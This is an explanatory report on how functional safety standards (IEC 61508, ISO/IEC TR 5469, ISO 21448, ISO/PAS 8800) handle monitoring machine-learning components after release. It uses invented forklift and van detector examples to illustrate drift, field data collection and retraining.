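# Monitoring the safety of AI systems after release under functional safety standards

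## Why approval before release is not enough for a learned component

Functional safety is the part of a machine's overall safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, gives the automatic train stop and the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant as examples. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2005), whose standard IEC 61508 is the basis for many others in the field, gives the simpler example of a machine with a rotating blade and an interlock that keeps the blade from turning while the cover is open. If the interlock fails, someone can lose a hand even though the blade has no fault.

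Engineers gather most of the evidence for such a system before anyone uses it. They analyse what could go wrong, write requirements, build the system, and test it against those requirements. Machine learning fits this sequence badly because a learned component's behaviour comes from training on example data, and a component that was safe when approved can become unsafe without any part of it breaking. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, the mature functional safety standards still did not cover such components in 2024, and some forbade them. The Bureau of Indian Standards published the same text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

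### Basic terms

TR 5469 takes its vocabulary from IEC 61508. Harm is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A safety function, such as the one the blade's interlock performs, brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there to protect against a specific hazardous event.

From here on, this report uses an example in which the company, its forklifts and all figures about them are invented. The company runs 200 driverless forklifts in its warehouses, each for 5,000 hours a year, for a fleet total of 1,000,000 operating hours a year. The hazard is a forklift moving among people on foot. The safety function stops the forklift when a person is in or near its path. It relies on a camera and a person detector, which is a neural network that marks the people in each image.

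IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for how reliable a safety function must be. For a function in continuous or frequent use, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average, and each further level divides that limit by ten. SIL 2 therefore requires fewer than one per million hours, a limit of about one a year across the whole forklift fleet. Nobody can establish such figures for software by counting failures alone, so the level also prescribes how carefully engineers must work. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a British guide, describes the SIL as a matter of confidence, based partly on engineering judgement about which methods suit which level of risk.

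IEC 61508 divides safety work into a life cycle of sixteen phases. These run from the concept and the analysis of hazards and risks, through requirements, construction, installation and validation, to operation, modification and decommissioning. When engineers modify the system, they return to whichever earlier phase the change affects. The standard has therefore always covered operation, but for a conventional system the main aim in that phase is to keep the equipment in the state in which it passed validation.

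The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use. The top claim in the forklifts' safety case might be that the trucks injure people less often than a stated limit. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the detector finds nearly everyone within ten metres in the lighting of these warehouses. Much of what follows concerns these narrower claims, because they are the ones that go out of date.

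### Broken parts, design errors and insufficiencies

Safety engineers have long distinguished random hardware failures from systematic faults. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia of Occupational Health and Safety, random hardware failures come from physical causes such as wear, while systematic faults are errors in specification or design that show up under a particular combination of inputs or conditions. A forklift camera that fails after four years is a random hardware failure. Replacing the camera fixes it, and past records give a fair idea of how many cameras will fail next year. A programming error that freezes the image whenever the clock passes midnight is a systematic fault. All 200 trucks have it, and replacing cameras does not help because only a change to the design or the process behind it removes the cause.

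A detector can also miss a person when the camera works properly and the code does exactly what its programmers intended. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022), a road-vehicle standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), is devoted to this kind of failure. Its central term is "functional insufficiency", a gap in the specification or a limit of technical performance that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, a car's automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. The weak classification is the insufficiency, and the circumstances that made the sign look like a car are the triggering condition.

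Functional insufficiencies are hard to separate from systematic faults, and ISO concedes that they could be read as a kind of systematic fault. The practical difference is where engineers start looking. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, they assume that the intended function is safe and look for deviations from it. That search will miss a detector that performs as designed but is not good enough. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on error models for automated driving, describes ISO 26262's coverage of functional insufficiencies in AI components as inadequate, whereas ISO 21448 includes them explicitly. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, keeps this division between the two standards and extends both to AI.

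### Where the usual assumptions fail

According to the Institution of Engineering and Technology, safety arguments traditionally rest on proof that a system operates deterministically and is safe across all its functions. This proof is difficult for a learned component because it requires a written specification to test against, an environment that the engineers know, and behaviour that does not change. Determinism in the narrow sense is rarely the problem, since most trained networks give the same output whenever they receive the same image.

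Complete specifications are hard to write even for ordinary software. The same guide gives the example of a rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light, which does not allow for a signal stuck on red or a police officer waving traffic through. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace the resulting behaviour back to the sentence that caused it, but for a learned component there may be no such sentence. Developers turn to machine learning because no one can state in terms of pixels what a person looks like, so the choice of training data takes the place of the specification. TR 5469 states the consequence: "What is not in the data cannot be learned." If the training images show people of only one ethnic group, the detector may fail to identify others. A reviewer will find no faulty requirement in the documents, because the gap exists only in the images.

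The environment can also change after release. Training data reflect how often each kind of input *x*, such as a camera image, occurs (*p(x)*) and which output *y* is correct for it (*p(y|x)*). Data drift is a change in *p(x)* over time. For example, when a technician replaces a sensor with a variant that has a different bias voltage, or when the seasons or lighting change, the model receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. The Bureau of Indian Standards text also uses the term for cases where the training data never matched the application. Tests before release may catch that mismatch, but they cannot catch changes that happen later.

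Concept drift is a change in *p(y|x)*, so that the right answer to the same input becomes a different one. TR 5469 describes a model that judges, from distance measurements, how close an operator may safely come to a machine. Someone then speeds the machine up. The safe distance grows, while the measurements look just as they always did. (The report's own definition has concept drift going together with a change in the inputs, which this example contradicts. The example is the better guide.)

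Suppose a forklift needs half a second to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². At 2 m/s it stops in two metres, one while reacting and one while braking. If the company raises the speed to 3 m/s, the stopping distance becomes 3.75 metres, which now includes a person three metres ahead who was previously outside it. If the network has learned to flag only people within the old stopping distance, it will still not flag this person, and someone who compares this year's images with last year's will see no difference.

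Developers usually correct drift by retraining the model, which breaks the assumption that its behaviour is fixed. In conventional software, engineers try to design the measures against different risks so that they do not interfere, and then verify each separately. A trained model cannot be divided this way, and data that developers add to reduce one risk can impair its handling of another. Suppose the forklift company adds several thousand images of people in dim aisles to the training data. The new version detects more people in dim aisles, but perhaps fewer who are crouching beside a pallet. A reviewer could not find this loss by checking for changes in the code. Test results for the old version are therefore weak evidence about the new one, and a company that retrains every few months must establish each time whether the model is still safe.

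A component that keeps learning in service is even harder to approve before release, because its behaviour moves away from what was tested. The example classification in TR 5469 therefore allows such learning only where the AI has no influence on a safety function. Elsewhere, the model stays frozen between releases, which keeps its behaviour fixed but prevents it from adapting when its surroundings change.

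### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether developers know of them at release and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. The areas below follow the standard's numbering, but the forklift examples are invented.

| Area | Status at release | Forklift case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A person in a bright vest crosses a lit aisle, and the detector finds them in every test |
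| 2 | Known, hazardous | Low sun through a loading door dazzles the camera |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A person kneels behind a pallet in mirror-like film, which no one has thought of |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | A new kind of pallet arrives, and the detector still finds everyone |

Work before release shrinks areas 2 and 3. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains that identifying a hazard moves it from area 3 to area 2, and mitigating it moves it to area 1. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for a learned pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, describes the same process. When validation reveals an unknown hazardous scenario, the scenario becomes known and the developers then have to deal with it. The size of an area reflects how many scenarios it contains, not how much risk they pose. Reichenbächer,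 Hipp and Bringmann (2024) stress in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* that the severity of the harm and the probability of the scenario also matter, so one common scenario left in area 3 can pose more risk than a hundred rare ones.

Area 3 need not be empty at release. The standard requires that the likelihood of meeting an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour be "sufficiently small", as quoted in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). Developers might try to meet this criterion through testing alone. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) work through the standard's example for false emergency braking. The example derives a tolerable rate from traffic statistics on how far human drivers travel per rear-end collision. It treats the hazardous events as a Poisson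 process, meaning that they occur independently and at a constant average rate.

Under that model, if the true rate is *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing no event in *T* hours is *e*^(−*λT*). To have 95% confidence that the rate is below *λ*, a tester must see no event for about 3/*λ* hours, the point at which that chance falls to 0.05. For the forklifts, the SIL 2 limit is one event per million hours, so the test would take about three million hours. Ten prototypes running 5,000 hours a year each would need sixty years. Betschinske and colleagues report the same difficulty for road vehicles, where testing the higher levels of automation would take an infeasible amount of driving. They also examined the known ways to reduce the effort and found that all had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving in the field.

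Simulation helps, and developers can randomly vary the parameters of a scenario to find unexpected behavior, but a simulator contains only what someone put into it. The more basic problem with waiting is that the formula holds only if the rate is constant, and drift and retraining both change it. After sixty years of testing, the result would describe an old version of the detector in a warehouse whose lamps, pallets and speed limit had since changed.

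A safe scenario can also become hazardous. The scenario with a person three metres ahead of the truck was in area 1 until the company raised the truck's speed. Because of changes like this, the risk evaluation stays open after a successful release. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues' summary of the standard, developers may have to reconsider it when a new hazard, insufficiency or triggering condition is found, or when an assumption about the environment or the traffic rules no longer holds.

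### Monitoring in the machine and across the fleet

Monitoring after release means two rather different activities, and people often use the one word for both.

A runtime monitor is a mechanism in the running system that detects a dangerous input, output or state in time to act on it. On a forklift, it might check whether the camera image is too dark or blurred to trust and, if so, slow or stop the truck. It works on one truck, in one encounter. In the example above, the truck has half a second to react, and the monitor's check has to fit within that time along with the rest of the reaction.

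Field monitoring means collecting data from systems in service, usually across a fleet and over weeks or months, for people to review. The reviewers then decide whether to retrain the detector, restrict the trucks to certain aisles, or withdraw them. Under TR 5469, monitoring is meant to show whether the system still performs as it should and whether the assumptions behind its safety still hold. Betschinske and colleagues note that under ISO 21448 it also checks the residual risk that the developers estimated at release. They based that estimate on limited testing, and a million fleet hours a year is far more exposure than any prototype had.

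On-board monitoring and field monitoring cannot replace each other. If the detector overlooks a kneeling person in a clear, well-lit image, a monitor that checks image quality will not react, and the truck drives on. Field monitoring may reveal some weeks later that near misses cluster around kneeling people, but that is too late to protect the first of them. Field monitoring can also use records of the machine's own interventions, which are among the best data a fleet produces. Reichenbächer and colleagues describe an on-board recorder that captures the scenarios in which a car's emergency system reacted or the driver unexpectedly took over. On the forklifts, the same recorder would store every emergency stop. It would store nothing about a person whom the detector missed and the truck happened not to hit, unless another sensor detected the person or a witness noticed.

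## What the general industrial standards require after release

Well before forklifts used neural networks, IEC 61508 required companies to record how their safety systems performed in service and compare the results with the designers' assumptions. The second edition, published in April 2010, is still current (IEC, 2010). Its requirements for the operating phase are better suited to equipment that wears out than to a trained model.

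### Duties during operation and maintenance

IEC 61508 requires a safety system to have an operation and maintenance plan before it goes into service. The plan sets out the routine work that keeps the system as designed, the precautions staff must take while part of it is out of action, and the records they must keep. IEC 61511, which adapts the standard to the process industry, has a clause on the same subject. According to ProcessOnline's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance*, the clause is meant to maintain the required safety integrity level (SIL) of each safety function during operation and maintenance, and the planning must cover inspection, proof testing, and preventive and breakdown maintenance.

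A proof test checks for failures that have stayed hidden because nobody has needed the safety function. Suppose a chemical plant has a valve that must close when the pressure in a tank rises too high, which happens once every several years. If the valve seizes, nobody notices until the next test or the next emergency. If valves seize at a constant rate *λ* and technicians test them every *T* hours, a failure stays hidden for *T*/2 hours on average, so the chance that the valve is stuck when the plant needs it is about *λT*/2. If *λ* is two failures per million hours and technicians test the valve once a year (every 8,760 hours), that chance is 0.0088. For functions that act this rarely, IEC 61508 defines the SILs by this probability instead of by failures per hour. The valve meets the SIL 2 requirement of less than 0.01.

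Field records show whether the calculation still holds. Staff log each test, each failure and each demand (an occasion when the safety function has to act). IEC 61508 requires procedures for checking whether the failure and demand rates match those assumed during design. If the records show that valves actually seize four times per million hours, the probability is 0.0175 and the function no longer meets SIL 2. Testing every six months lowers the probability to 0.0088, which meets SIL 2 again. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, has published guidelines for this kind of follow-up, which cover performance indicators with target values and how to classify failures, calculate updated failure rates and change the test interval.

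### What these duties miss in a trained model

The same methods work for the forklifts' brakes, relays and cameras, but they reveal far fewer faults in the person detector. Suppose a technician puts a standard dummy in front of each truck once a year and checks that the truck stops. This test will reveal a worn brake or a scratched lens. But the network does not wear, so if it detected the dummy on the first day, it will almost certainly detect it five years later, whatever has changed elsewhere in the warehouse. Shortening *T* helps with the valve because hidden failures build up between tests, but the detector's weakness with people who kneel behind pallets was there from the start, and repeating a test that does not include a kneeling person will never reveal it.

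The demand log has a different defect, which is that it records only the demands the safety function detects. Suppose someone steps into a truck's path once per operating hour, or a million times a year across the fleet, and the detector misses one of these people. The log shows 999,999 stops. The next year, new lamps raise the number of misses to ten, which takes the fleet from the SIL 2 limit to the SIL 1 limit, and the log shows 999,990 stops. If the encounters are independent, their yearly total varies by about a thousand by chance (the square root of a million), so nobody could notice a fall of nine. Accident records will include a miss that injures someone, but only after the harm has happened.

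The log is more useful for false alarms, because each one leaves a record of a stop with nobody in front of the truck. A sudden rise in such stops suggests that the inputs have changed. The company can also use the log to correct the designers' estimate of exposure. If people step in front of the trucks twice an hour instead of once, an unchanged detector will miss twice as many of them, and the company can learn this without knowing anything about the network.

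Test records can show that a valve's assumed failure rate is wrong, but the detector may have no assumed rate to check unless the safety case supplies one. The third edition's voting draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), allows engineers to claim that a safety function meets its target failure rate if they have met all the requirements, even though they usually cannot quantify its systematic failures.

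### Changes to the system

IEC 61508 requires an authorised request before anyone modifies a safety system, followed by an analysis of how the change affects functional safety. The example documents in IEC (1997), a draft of the first edition, include a modification request, an impact analysis report and a modification log, with separate sets for the overall system and its software.

This duty would have helped when the forklift company raised the trucks' speed from 2 to 3 m/s. The standard covers changes to the equipment as well as to its safety system, so the company should have analysed the effect of the new speed before using it. A competent analyst would have compared the longer stopping distance with the distance at which the network had learned to flag people. Impact analysis can detect concept drift when the drift results from a decision that someone has to submit for approval.

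Much drift begins without a modification request. For example, the autumn sun may begin to shine through the loading door, or a supplier may switch to a glossier pallet wrap. The safety system stays exactly as the engineers approved it, so there is no proposed change to analyse.

The rules on independent assessment have a related gap in timing. Under the 1997 draft, assessors must consider every phase of the life cycle and recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. How independent they should be during operation and modification depends on the possible harm. If a failure could kill one person, the draft recommends at least an independent person, or an independent department where factors such as novel technology or a lack of experience with similar designs make that more appropriate. Both factors would apply to the forklifts' detector. The draft requires an assessment before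 the hazards are present, which here means before the trucks drive among people, but it leaves the timing of later assessments to the plan.

### What ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes

Clause 9.2.5 of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, explains that a model can drift even after a systematic and comprehensive analysis of its behaviour, because its training data are biased towards the conditions when they were collected. Retraining the model means updating the software, which the clause describes as a significant undertaking in functional safety. Developers consider the update procedures from the earliest stages of design. The discussion of concept drift in TR 5469 mentions two of the difficulties, knowing when it is safe to install an update and detecting a failed one. For instance, a forklift that loses its wireless connection halfway through a download must not begin the next shift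 with an incomplete model.

Clause 9.3.4, on field monitoring, also covers the choice of performance measures and warns that a single metric can obscure safety problems. Suppose one person in a thousand is kneeling and the rest are standing. A detector that finds everyone standing but only half of those kneeling still finds 99.95% of people overall, so the overall figure obscures how often it misses kneeling people. The clause therefore describes the use of several metrics, including the rate of safety-related misclassifications.

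To calculate any of these figures in service, the company has to know who was really in front of the truck. During testing, it learns this from what TR 5469 calls a test oracle, a source of information for deciding whether a test has passed. The oracle is usually a label that a person has attached to each image in the test set. Images from a working warehouse have no such labels, and the clause on field monitoring does not explain how to replace them.

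Clause 9.5 deals with incidents. Once a system is in operation, its incident statistics provide continuing evidence of its safety, and reported incidents can be used as new test scenarios. Where developers cannot prove that a core function is correct, they derive an acceptable failure rate for it from the target for the whole system. If the forklifts' designers reserve half of the SIL 2 limit for hardware, the detector may cause at most 0.5 dangerous failures per million hours. With one encounter an hour, it may miss at most one person in two million encounters. With two encounters an hour, the limit tightens to one in four million, even though the detector has not changed. The old duty to compare demand rates with the design assumptions is therefore useful for a learned component.

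These three clauses describe a sensible way to look after a model, but they set no limits. Clause 9.2.5 gives no interval for checking for drift. Under clause 9.3.4, "intervening actions are considered" when the assumptions behind a system's safety no longer hold, so a company could consider them and then carry on as before. Clause 9.5 describes recording field data as viable "if conditions allow". It sets no minimum amount of data and no number of incidents that should lead to a restriction or a recall.

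The most concrete advice on change is in an annex of TR 5469 that interprets each technique in IEC 61508's software part for AI. It describes planning before release for every foreseeable event that could require a modification, including detected anomalies and changing demands on the system. Developers might write a "model change protocol" that defines what to do in each case. TR 5469 divides AI technology into three classes. Existing standards are sufficient for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. The annex applies to Class I, but the report's example of a camera network that detects pedestrians belongs to Class II. The forklifts' detector would also belong to Class II, so the annex was not written for it, though its developers can still borrow the advice on change protocols.

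### Requirements and guidance

In international standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The clauses of TR 5469 on drift, field monitoring and incidents contain neither word. The document uses the present tense to describe what developers do. Because it is a Technical Report, it is informative and sets no requirements that anyone could fail to meet.

Under the conformance clause in the 2025 draft of IEC 61508, a company must demonstrate that it has satisfied all the relevant requirements to the specified criteria, such as the safety integrity level (SIL), and has therefore met the objectives of each clause. It can do so with a safety case. This requirement does not have the force of law by itself, because IEC publishes its standards as recommendations for international use. It becomes binding when a law or contract refers to it, and it gains practical weight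 when a regulator accepts it as proof.

The *Discipline guidance* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator for workplace safety, shows the practical value of that acceptance. HSE's assessors judge the maintenance and operation of control and instrumentation systems against clause 16 of IEC 61511. If a company claims conformity with the standard and supports the claim with documents, HSE accepts this as a sufficient demonstration, so both the company and the assessor know what evidence is needed. TR 5469 offers only advice, so if a company cited it for its field monitoring, the assessor would have no criterion against which to check the result.

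According to a guide from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, companies in Britain normally show that an established technology is safe by following standards and recognised codes of practice. Where none exist, they can argue from first principles, and the institution recommends a precautionary approach if the consequences could be severe and there is uncertainty. The methods for building AI differ so much from those in conventional safety standards that developers cannot show compliance in the usual way, so the institution expects them to make alternative safety arguments. The guide offers considerations for doing so, but the institution warns that following this advice alone may not be enough to comply with the law.

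The guide's firmest advice on operation is to control the configuration of everything that affects the system's behaviour, including the data, the development of the algorithm, third-party code and AI tools, as well as the hardware and software that engineers already track. For the forklifts, this would mean recording which model version each truck ran on a given day and which images that version was trained on. Without that record, an investigator who found a cluster of near misses could not tell whether an update had caused them.

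The guide also says it is critical that people use a system only in environments and contexts for which it has been validated. This is sound advice, but hard to follow without monitoring. A warehouse manager can read in the manual that the detector was validated for certain light levels, but is unlikely to know whether the new pallet wrap takes it outside the validated environment.

### The third edition and ISO/IEC TS 22440

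IEC is close to replacing the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. IEC (2026) lists voting on Part 1, the general requirements, as closed on 13 November 2026. Voting on the software part closed the same day. The *Standards Development* page of the 61508 Association, a British industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

Two of the changes would help after release. According to IEC's 2026 summary of the changes, the software part gains requirements on regression testing, in which engineers repeat earlier tests after a change to see whether it has broken anything. Such tests could reveal that a retrained detector has become worse at detecting people who crouch. According to IEC's summary of Part 6, which contains guidelines, that part covers how to estimate failure rates from field feedback with confidence intervals. The summary of changes also lists guidance for the software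 part on "data driven systems". This may be less relevant than it sounds, because in the 2010 edition the phrase refers to systems that engineers configure by entering data, such as the track layout for a railway signalling system.

The new edition adds little about AI in operation. In the list of changes to Part 1, the clarification on AI concerns the scope, and the related requirements cover only hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance. The 2025 draft covers Class II software only in combination with the "additional requirements" of ISO/IEC TS 22440. If the final text keeps this wording, a company that uses a trained model to detect people will have to look in that document for most of what applies specifically to its model.

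TS 22440 is a Technical Specification, which ranks below a full international standard but can still contain requirements. It is meant to turn the subject matter of TR 5469 into three parts, with requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples of application in Part 3. The *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2, from the British standards body BSI, describes a joint working group of the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee responsible for IEC 61508. *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's entry for Part 1, describes that part as intended for use with the applicable functional safety standards, so its requirements would not replace existing ones.

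The work is unfinished. ISO and IEC first planned a single document with both requirements and guidance, then registered Part 1 and Part 2 as separate projects on 6 May 2024. DIN began its own project on Part 1 in February 2025. Neither part has a later public stage on record. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, the IEC entry for Part 3 (the examples), shows that the comment period on a draft closed on 10 April 2026.

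The text of the drafts is not public, so people outside the committees cannot tell whether Part 1 will require field monitoring, set an interval for it, or oblige anyone to act on the results. The published scopes cover using AI within a safety function, using conventional safety functions to protect against an AI system, and using AI to develop safety functions. They do not mention drift or operation. BSI's statement of purpose describes the series as a guide to help developers of safety-related systems make decisions during design and implementation. It does not mention the companies that will run those systems for years afterwards and hold most of the data on how they behave.

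## What the road-vehicle standards require after release

The road-vehicle standards cover operation in more detail than the general industrial ones. ISO 26262 requires manufacturers to look for malfunctions in the field. In 2022, ISO 21448 added hazards that arise without a malfunction. In 2024, ISO/PAS 8800 added checking whether the safety case for an AI system still holds.

ISO sells the full texts. Its free previews contain headings, introductions and some definitions, so most public information about the operation clauses comes from those headings and from people who have written about the standards.

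These standards apply only to road vehicles, so they do not cover warehouse forklifts. Suppose the supplier of the forklifts' person detector also sells a version to a van manufacturer for automatic emergency braking. It is installed in 40,000 vans, which each drive 1,000 hours a year, or 40 million hours in total. A driver is always at the wheel, and the system brakes only when it detects a person or vehicle ahead and the driver has not reacted.

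### Malfunctions under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 requires a field-monitoring process for malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. A van's camera might stop working after a winter's exposure to road salt, or its control unit might restart on the motorway. The driver complains, a workshop finds the defective part, and if the same part keeps failing, the manufacturer traces the cause and replaces the part across the fleet.

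If a van brakes hard for a road sign, its camera and control unit will still pass the workshop's tests, and the mechanic may well close the case as "no fault found".

ISO 26262's risk ratings can further narrow what a manufacturer looks for. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity (S), how often vehicles are in a situation where it could do harm (exposure, E), and how easily the driver could control it (controllability, C). Together, these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, or a "QM" rating if ordinary quality management is enough. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analysed the hazardous event of a hands-off driving feature switching on where it should not. Under ISO 26262, they rated the event QM because the driver remains responsible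 for the vehicle. Under ISO 21448, they found that the same event could cause severe injuries (S2) and was only "normally controllable" (C2), which is enough to require an assessment of the residual risk. A manufacturer that monitored only components with an ASIL would overlook this event.

The rating also depends on an estimate of exposure, which can go out of date. In the ASIL table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, an event with S2 and C2 gets a QM rating if exposure is low (E2) and ASIL B if it is high (E4). If worn lane markings become common on the roads where people use the feature, exposure can rise from E2 to E4 without any change to the car. Exposure therefore needs checking in the field for the same reason as the demand rate in IEC 61508.

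### Insufficiencies under ISO 21448

*Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026), mentions a 2023 robotaxi incident in San Francisco. The technical investigation found no hardware or software failure. A process triggered only by malfunctions would have little to act on in such a case.

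Clause 13 of ISO 21448 covers the time after end users can activate the function. ISO (2022) added this clause, which was not in the 2019 version. The clause has two main parts, "Topics for observation" and a process for evaluating and resolving issues. It takes up about four pages in the draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021).

The topics presumably include anything that could require the risk to be evaluated again, such as a new triggering condition or a change in traffic rules. Foreseeable misuse is also within the standard's scope. To resolve an issue, someone has to decide whether the behaviour is acceptable. ISO defines an "acceptance criterion" for this purpose, representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk.

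Suppose the van manufacturer has accepted at most one unjustified hard braking per million driving hours. That allows 40 a year across the fleet, or 3.3 a month. In March, there are twelve. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, a month with twelve or more would occur about once in 5,000 months, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The engineers then find that nine of the twelve happened beside a new type of reflective sign at roadworks, which they identify as a new triggering condition.

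Clause 8 of ISO 21448 lists remedies such as modifying the system, restricting the function and handing over authority, for instance to the driver. The manufacturer could stop the vans from braking automatically at roadworks until it has a better detector. This would end the false alarms but also remove protection from road workers on foot, so this restriction needs a risk evaluation too.

ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on situational awareness from complex sensors and algorithms. It does not cover an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance, but ISO gives such a controller as an example of a system that ISO/PAS 8800 covers.

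### ISO/PAS 8800, clause 14

ISO states in the introduction to PAS 8800 that it could not write detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because AI has too many applications and changes too fast. The document focuses instead on principles for building each project's assurance argument, which other standards call a safety case. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld count 49 mandatory requirements in clauses 7 to 15. Clause 14, "Measures during operation", takes up about ten pages.

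In the life-cycle diagram adapted from the standard, the manufacturer checks during operation whether the assurance argument is still valid. If it is not, the manufacturer goes back to the safety requirements for the AI system or to measures elsewhere in the vehicle.

The steps in the table below follow ISO's headings. The inputs, outputs and checks are inferences from those headings and from ordinary safety practice, and the wording of the requirements may differ.

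| Step | Input | Output | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning for operation (14.4) | Risks remaining at release; assumptions in the argument | A plan with activities, data and responsible people | Whether the plan predates release and covers each assumption |
| Re-evaluating the argument (14.5) | The current argument; field results; known changes | A dated decision on whether the argument holds | Whether reviews happened on time and used the field results |
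| Technical safety measures (14.6.2) | Conditions in which the AI performs badly | Monitors, limits and fallback reactions | Whether each measure works when testers create the condition |
| Guidance and misuse prevention (14.6.3) | Foreseeable kinds of misuse | Instructions, warnings and locks | Whether users understand them and misuse declines |
| Field data collection (14.7) | The plan; vehicles in service | Records of events, conditions, hours driven and software versions | Whether the records could reveal that a claim is false |
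| Field risk evaluation (14.8.1) | Events and hours driven | A risk estimate compared with the acceptance criterion | Whether a second analyst reaches the same result |
| Countermeasures (14.8.2) | A risk above the limit | A correction or restriction, with a deadline | Whether it reached the affected vehicles and reduced the risk |
| Retraining to redeployment (14.8.3) | New data; revised requirements | An approved version and an updated argument | Whether validation and approval came before installation |

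Planning has to come before release because it determines what the vans can record. If they do not store images from the seconds before they brake, nobody can later find out what the detector mistook for a vehicle. The plan should also cover information from outside the fleet. If the argument depends on road signs looking as they did in the training data, the manufacturer needs to know about new signs before the vans encounter them.

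The heading of 14.5 is "Continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument", but it gives no period. A fixed review date is useful for slow changes that never cause an alarm, but it is too slow for the road signs. If the next annual review were in January, the vans would brake without cause about 120 times between March and December, against a limit of 33. The manufacturer therefore also needs a rule for starting a review early, such as when a monthly count exceeds a set number. An assessor could check this rule against the records more easily than a general promise to keep the argument under review.

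*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that makes such a review more concrete. Developers write possible objections, called "defeaters", into the safety case beside the claims they would undermine. They must then refute each objection or explicitly accept it as residual risk. For the vans, one defeater might be that the detector confuses signs with vehicles. If the developers had dismissed it, the twelve events in March would show that they were wrong. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also attaches measurements to the claims.

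Annex G of PAS 8800 catalogues technical measures. The August 2024 draft covers shifts in the data distribution, inputs unlike the training data, monitoring of a changing environment, and modification of the model. The annex is informative, so a manufacturer can choose other measures, but an assessor can still test the ones it chose. For example, if a van is meant to warn the driver when low sun dazzles the camera, a tester can point a bright lamp at the lens and see whether the warning appears.

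Detecting misuse requires different data depending on how the misuse leads to harm. ISO 21448 distinguishes direct from indirect misuse. Activating a motorway function in a city, where the car then fails to react to a stop sign, is direct misuse because it helps trigger the hazard. Falling asleep while supervising a hands-free system is indirect misuse because it doesn't cause the system's error but leaves nobody to correct it. Location data can reveal that a function was used on the wrong kind of road, but detecting a sleeping driver also requires monitoring the driver. For both kinds of misuse, an instruction in the manual is weak evidence of prevention until field data show that drivers follow it.

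Having a driver also makes field data easier to collect from the van than from the forklifts. When the driver brakes hard for a pedestrian and the system has not reacted, the van can store the scene as a possible miss, though a calm swerve would probably leave no record. The scope of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), an abandoned draft for a new edition, points to a further weakness in field monitoring, through which AI outside the vehicle can indirectly affect safety. The manufacturer might, for example, use a second model on its servers to sort the stored scenes. If that model also confuses signs with vehicles, it may discard the twelve events as justified braking. The draft covered interactions with such external AI, but not its development.

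The supplier and the vehicle manufacturer must work together to evaluate field risk. PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards. The supplier can count how often the detector mistakes a sign for a vehicle, but the harm depends on whether the van is on an empty street or has a lorry close behind it.

The result also depends on how the manufacturer set its limit. Abbaspour and colleagues name several principles for setting it under ISO 21448, including that the new system be at least as safe as the existing one, that the new risks be weighed against the safety benefit, and that risk be as low as reasonably practicable. Twelve false brakings in a month might be unacceptable under the first principle, when compared with last year's van, but acceptable under the second if the system also prevented 50 collisions. An assessor should therefore check that the manufacturer chose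 its principle before seeing the figures.

ISO covers countermeasures under a separate heading from retraining, which is sensible. Engineers can send a restriction to the vans within days, while collecting sign images, retraining the detector and testing it may take months. The restriction is also easier to analyse because engineers know exactly what they have switched off.

The last heading lists retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment. Revalidation and reapproval are separate steps, so someone has to take responsibility for the release after seeing the test results, including any loss of performance on people who crouch or kneel. Redeployment can also be difficult. An interviewee in Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld's thesis said it is hard to replace the software of a single control unit in a five-year-old vehicle, because it has to work with the software in all the other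 units. Some vans may therefore keep the old detector for a long time, and the manufacturer has to monitor both versions. The thesis also cites Ashmore and colleagues' 2021 survey of assurance methods for machine learning, which found that the methods were least mature at the deployment stage and identified updating deployed models as an open problem.

### Automated driving and ISO/TS 5083

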